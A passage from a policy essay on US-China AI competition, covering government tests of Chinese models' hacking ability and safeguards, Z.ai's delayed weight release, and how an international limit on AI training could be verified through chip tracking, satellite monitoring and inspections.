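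A fairer complaint is that CAISI's 2026 comparison of safeguards tested Chinese and American models under different conditions. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own machines, but it tested the American models with the extra filters their developers add for the public. Z.ai's own service may have filters that the test missed. CAISI disclosed the difference in setup, and the comparison is reasonable for a business that plans to host a downloaded model, but it does not show which company is more careful when it runs its own service.

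There are also good reasons to treat the numbers as real measurements. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results. It reproduced the developers' own scores on some tests to check that it had configured the models properly, and it used a prompt from Z.ai; without that prompt, the mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10%. It also published results that did not suit Washington. In 2025 it said DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

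Other testers have reached compatible conclusions. Japan's AI safety institute found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. In tests by the private company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

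The scores are therefore fairly trustworthy, more so than the conclusions politicians draw from them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee cited the centre's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model for hacking, and recommended that the country "Build the American Alternative". It also declared that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in hacking, but its evidence was that GLM-5.3 roughly matched an American model from five months earlier, which is little different from six. A more capable American open model would carry the same risk of misuse, since anyone could download that too.

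### Has looking responsible made AI safer?

Z.ai is the best example of a company taking a precaution it could have skipped. Then called Zhipu, it was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. When it launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

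Z.ai's two-week restriction gave defenders some time to fix the security flaws the model can find. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the weights then became public, and that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used them. The House investigators estimate that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

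Z.ai's reasons for waiting are unclear. It may have wanted to look responsible to foreign customers, or feared American restrictions, since Washington was considering rules for open models at the time. It may also have been responding to American testers, who had just published a list of its previous model's weaknesses. Any of these motives would mean that the competition had done some good, but Z.ai's engineers may simply have been worried about what they had built.

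Commercial pressure could also explain the better resistance to hijacking, because competition for trust improves the kinds of safety that buyers notice. Companies will not give an agent access to their email if a stranger can take it over, but customers have much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help someone else build a weapon. That may be why Z.ai's model did well against hijacking and poorly on biology.

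The record is worse for governments. Neither the United States nor China has adopted a stricter rule on catastrophic risk that is clearly attributable to the other's example, and American officials more often cite China as a reason to avoid new rules. The rivalry has done much more to create institutions, including WAICO and the American export programme.

### Rules that cost little to keep

Both governments gain from endorsing broad texts and would gain little by breaking them, since the texts forbid almost nothing. Countries that join WAICO or buy an American package get training or equipment. These incentives to comply would be tested only if membership required a developer to delay or withhold a profitable model.

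American testers can examine Chinese models more easily than Chinese testers can examine American ones. Americans can download Chinese models without asking permission, while the leading American models are closed and their developers do not offer them in China. China's registration process is opaque to foreigners, as is the American framework, which is unpublished.

The best evidence of changed behaviour is Z.ai's two-week delay, which might have happened anyway. The rivalry has not slowed, but part of it has moved into summits, standards and test results. Losing there does less harm than losing a military contest, but a safety finding can quickly become a sales argument. Other countries would trust American test results more if Washington published American failures as readily as Chinese ones.

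## What the two countries could check and share

The promises the United States and China have made to each other about AI require little of either country and involve no inspectors. Researchers in both countries have proposed more demanding arrangements, in which the two governments would limit the training of new models, check each other's data centres and work together on safety. Neither government has adopted any of these, so we don't yet know whether they would work.

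### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating only partly explains why rivals seldom limit their weapons. Another reason is the transparency-security trade-off. A state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it.

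In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race, all of which they can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the effort. If S is 5, λ is 0.1, G is 30 and k is 1, then τ must be at least 1/3.

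Too much openness also rules out a deal, because the watching state can learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep it. If that happens when τ reaches 1/2, any inspections that put τ between 1/3 and 1/2 will work. If it happens at 1/4, no deal is possible. In general, a deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating. If inspections revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

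Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept other countries suspicious and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could track, but not armies or air forces. Wider limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they might have exposed its military weaknesses.

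Other scholars think domestic politics matters more, and Vaynman has since given it a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, her 2026 book argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

### What each country would have to expose

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to see more when the uses look alike, and their inspections will expose more secrets when the technology is widespread. General-purpose AI has both problems, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone, because such a project would need unusually large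 data centres, and a country could keep its military AI in other buildings.

That separation mostly doesn't exist yet. The companies that train the largest models also serve ordinary customers and government agencies, often with the same kinds of chips. Governments could make them move their largest training runs to dedicated sites. This would be expensive, but it might do more than any new monitoring device to make inspections acceptable.

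The two countries also have different things to hide. The best American models are closed, so a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would be close to files worth stealing. An American inspector at Moonshot would learn little about a model that anyone can download, but much more about the company's chips. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips, an honest inventory would confirm it. Beijing would probably want an amnesty for past smuggling before it declared anything.

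### A training limit, from declaration to check

Suppose the two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about 290 days.

Each country would begin by declaring its AI data centres, chips and large training runs, so that the other would know how much computing power it has and where. The obvious way to cheat would be to leave out a site.

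Inspectors could then count the chips and set up cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think countries could start doing this immediately. But Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that inspectors could also learn about a site's hardware and its weak points.

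Inspectors would look for undeclared chips by comparing their counts with production records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own chip factories would also have to show inspectors their records, which Beijing would find much harder to accept.

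Production records can't locate chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but it had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Its search covered only large sites, so governments could locate more. Future chips could also report their location by answering signals from several servers, since the delay in each answer shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. However, someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

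Satellites can look for hidden data centres by their cooling equipment, without revealing anything the other side could not already see. They can reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. If the limit on training were 10²⁷ operations, a hidden site of that size would need about eight years to reach it, so satellites would be good enough at first. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If a dangerous model came to need only 10²⁶ operations, the governments would have to lower the limit, and the same site could reach it in 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become impractical before tracking new ones or monitoring known ones does. A cheat could also link several small sites into one training run, and Scher and Thiergart think sites with as few as 5,000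 chips may need monitoring.

Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, they would still need to check how they were being used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous checks inside data centres. If inspectors could not be sure that chips were idle or doing permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites.

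The easiest way for a country to cheat at this stage is to claim that chips used for training are serving customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger streams of data that training sends between groups. An inspector could check the cables without reading any code. The method works less well when a model spends most of its training producing practice answers, because that looks much like ordinary use.

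The last step is to check the records. Each data centre would log what its chips did, and inspectors would confirm that the chip-hours unaccounted for were too few for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 700 million H100-hours. A country with a million H100s has 8.8 billion H100-hours a year, so its records would have to account for at least 92% of them to rule out such a run. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, they would have to account for more than 99%.

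Inspectors could test the logs by rerunning samples of the declared work. This step would expose the most confidential information, because the samples contain a company's code and data. Inspectors would have to rerun them in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, which would be hard to arrange. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists detecting code and data designed to pass such spot checks as an unsolved problem.

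Baker and colleagues propose that machines do much of the checking. Security features inside the chips could record their activity, devices on the network cables could compare the traffic with the declared work, and meters could show whether power use matches it too. Ideally, the other government would learn only whether the records were true. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the equipment would raise the chance of detection without exposing more secrets. But much of this equipment does not exist yet, and each side would suspect the other of building in a back door. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying need far less preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

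### How long a pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries would have reason to keep a joint pause. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and needs 12 months to catch up. The leader therefore has a year to notice and respond if the follower secretly breaks the pause on the first day.

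Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later the follower cheated, the faster it would catch up. It would take 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two, even though its visible lag would not have changed.

Each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating without a response in time, and 1 from an open race. If inspectors would detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the response has to come within w months, they catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

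2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

which means that mw has to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.056. The agreement therefore works only while w is at least 6.9 months, and in the example w falls below that after 18.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
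|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these. A smaller lead also makes an agreement harder. A simpler formula from Gan, which ignores the growth in computing power, gives a catch-up time of just under four months if the lead is three months and the rate of learning from the leader is the same. That is too short for the agreement to hold even at the start, unless monitoring becomes much cheaper.

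The dates are illustrative, and Gan says he has no evidence to guide some of the values behind them. The model also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it. Yet in the same example, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of capability first, which would make an agreement easier to keep. But the cost of monitoring leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, and including them would make an agreement harder to keep.

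The result about growing computing power seems more reliable than the dates. It suggests that a pause on training should also limit the number of new chips, because the response time shrinks only while computing power grows. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review include a cap on chip production.

A more dangerous race doesn't always make an agreement easier to enforce. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than start racing again. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to resume racing doesn't deter it from cheating. In that case, the agreement can work only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

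### Which safety research is safe to share

Safety research can help a rival as well as protect against it. Bucknall and colleagues consider whether joint work would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do damage. They think rivals could work together more easily on verification tools and shared protocols, including security standards, than on shared computing infrastructure and evaluations.

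| Kind of work | Easier to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Ways to prove how much computing a training run used | Methods that depend on secret details of a country's chips |
| Security practices | Standards for protecting model weights, and ways to show that a developer meets them | A developer's actual defences |
| Evaluation methods | Testing software, and tests for bias or false answers | Tests of weapons knowledge, and tricks for getting a model's best performance |
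| Training techniques | Methods that developers have already published | New methods that make a model both safer and more useful |

Training techniques are the most difficult to share. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The technique makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but also much better at following instructions. A laboratory that shared an improved version of the technique would therefore help its competitor build a better product.

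Evaluations vary more in how safe they are to share. A test for help with biological weapons may contain information that a weapons maker would want, and a hostile developer could use it to train a model to score higher. Even a harmless instruction used in testing can show developers how to make models more capable. Testers found that models solved many more problems when told to "think step by step", and some developers then built the instruction into their products. The two governments could agree on how to run a sensitive test and report the result while each kept its own questions private.

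Verification tools are fairly safe to share, as the early nuclear locks were, because they check what a developer has said about a model and don't improve the model. The main risk is that one side hides a flaw in a tool and later uses it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Some of this exchange already happens. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

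### What policy documents and scientists agree on

In 2025 Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 policy documents from American and Chinese governments and companies. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted the risks and remedies into categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI rules. Documents from both countries expressed concern about unreliable systems and algorithms that nobody can explain, and called for many kinds of organisations to help govern AI.

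Such a comparison is useful for setting an agenda, but it is less useful for judging whether the two governments would accept the same rule, because they may use a word like "transparency" to mean different things. In China it often means that a company explains its algorithm to a regulator, while California's law requires companies to publish their safety policies. The US government has also changed its policy since some of the American documents were published.

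Scientists have agreed on more specific proposals at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings that began in Britain in 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they endorsed "red lines", including that no AI system should help people make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September they called on governments to register advanced models, report incidents to one another and pay for research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

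The two governments agreed on an incident channel two years after the Venice meeting, and American and Chinese experts had discussed AI and nuclear weapons unofficially for years before Biden and Xi made their promise in Lima. These meetings may have helped officials by working out wording and showing what the other side might accept. But the governments might have reached both agreements without them, since hotlines are an old idea and the danger of letting a computer start a nuclear war is obvious. The two countries have not agreed to the proposals that would constrain developers most, such as verifiable red lines and joint registration of models.

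Chinese and Western scholars now publish together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24, five days after the Shenzhen summit, discusses methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues say that practical arrangements will need more testing and discussions with the authorities and industry. The paper is therefore some way from being a negotiating position, but it is a sign that the subject is not taboo in China.

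### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that cooperation will give China American know-how and that nobody can verify the promises China makes in return. They are right about the know-how when it comes to new training techniques and the more sensitive evaluations. The risk is much smaller with a standard format for incident reports or a tool for proving how many chips a company used. Refusing all joint work would also limit what American researchers could learn from Chinese ones.

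The second objection has support from people who want verification to succeed. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research before they can be used. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get round the chip-based and device-based methods until there is much more progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers limits on research as well as on computing power, adds that publishing work on verification methods could guide people trying to evade them.

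Scher and Thiergart reply that human inspectors can often do the checking until the technology is ready. This is true, but it raises the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The less the technology can do, the more the inspectors have to see, and the less likely either government is to let them in. American officials gave a similar reason for rejecting the inspection protocol for biological weapons. Human inspection is therefore most promising for things that are not very secret, such as the number of chips in a building.

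A different reply is that in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, even poor verification would be enough. Gan's example supports the same conclusion, although it assumes a prisoner's dilemma. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching cheating in time is enough to deter it. But if the follower cheated anyway, it would have a 68% chance of succeeding. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence would end its independence would find that risk intolerable, even if the payoffs gave the rival no reason to cheat.

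Judging from these numbers, how much verification an agreement needs seems to depend on what it limits. The two countries could accept weak checks on a rule that every developer must test its models for help with biological weapons, because an undetected violation would bring little advantage. They would need very strong checks on a long pause in frontier training. Roussel and colleagues argue that such a pause can be in each state's interest, but they acknowledge that it could still be impractical without verification.

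### What could persuade both governments to try

China would have more reason to join an inspection system if verification also gave it access to chips, because it would gain little from a system that only preserved an American lead. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace some of its sweeping export bans with checks on how customers use the chips, which would let American companies sell more. But China would have to accept foreign monitoring of those chips, and it has already shown that it dislikes depending on American hardware.

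Like a cap on chips, a limit on training would push developers towards more efficient methods and longer-running models. If the limit covered only the largest runs, developers might train many specialised models below it. The limit could still reduce the danger if it gave safety researchers time to catch up, but a government that looked only at training runs would overestimate how much the rivalry had slowed.

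The two countries could learn much about verification before agreeing to any limits. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union invited each other's scientists to measure an underground nuclear explosion, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. Each side saw the other's instruments work before having to trust them, and two years later both ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. An equivalent for AI might use a few thousand ordinary chips in a third country and a model that is already public. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run among permitted work while the other tried to find it, and then they could swap roles. Both governments would learn how often cheating goes undetected without exposing their best models or military systems.
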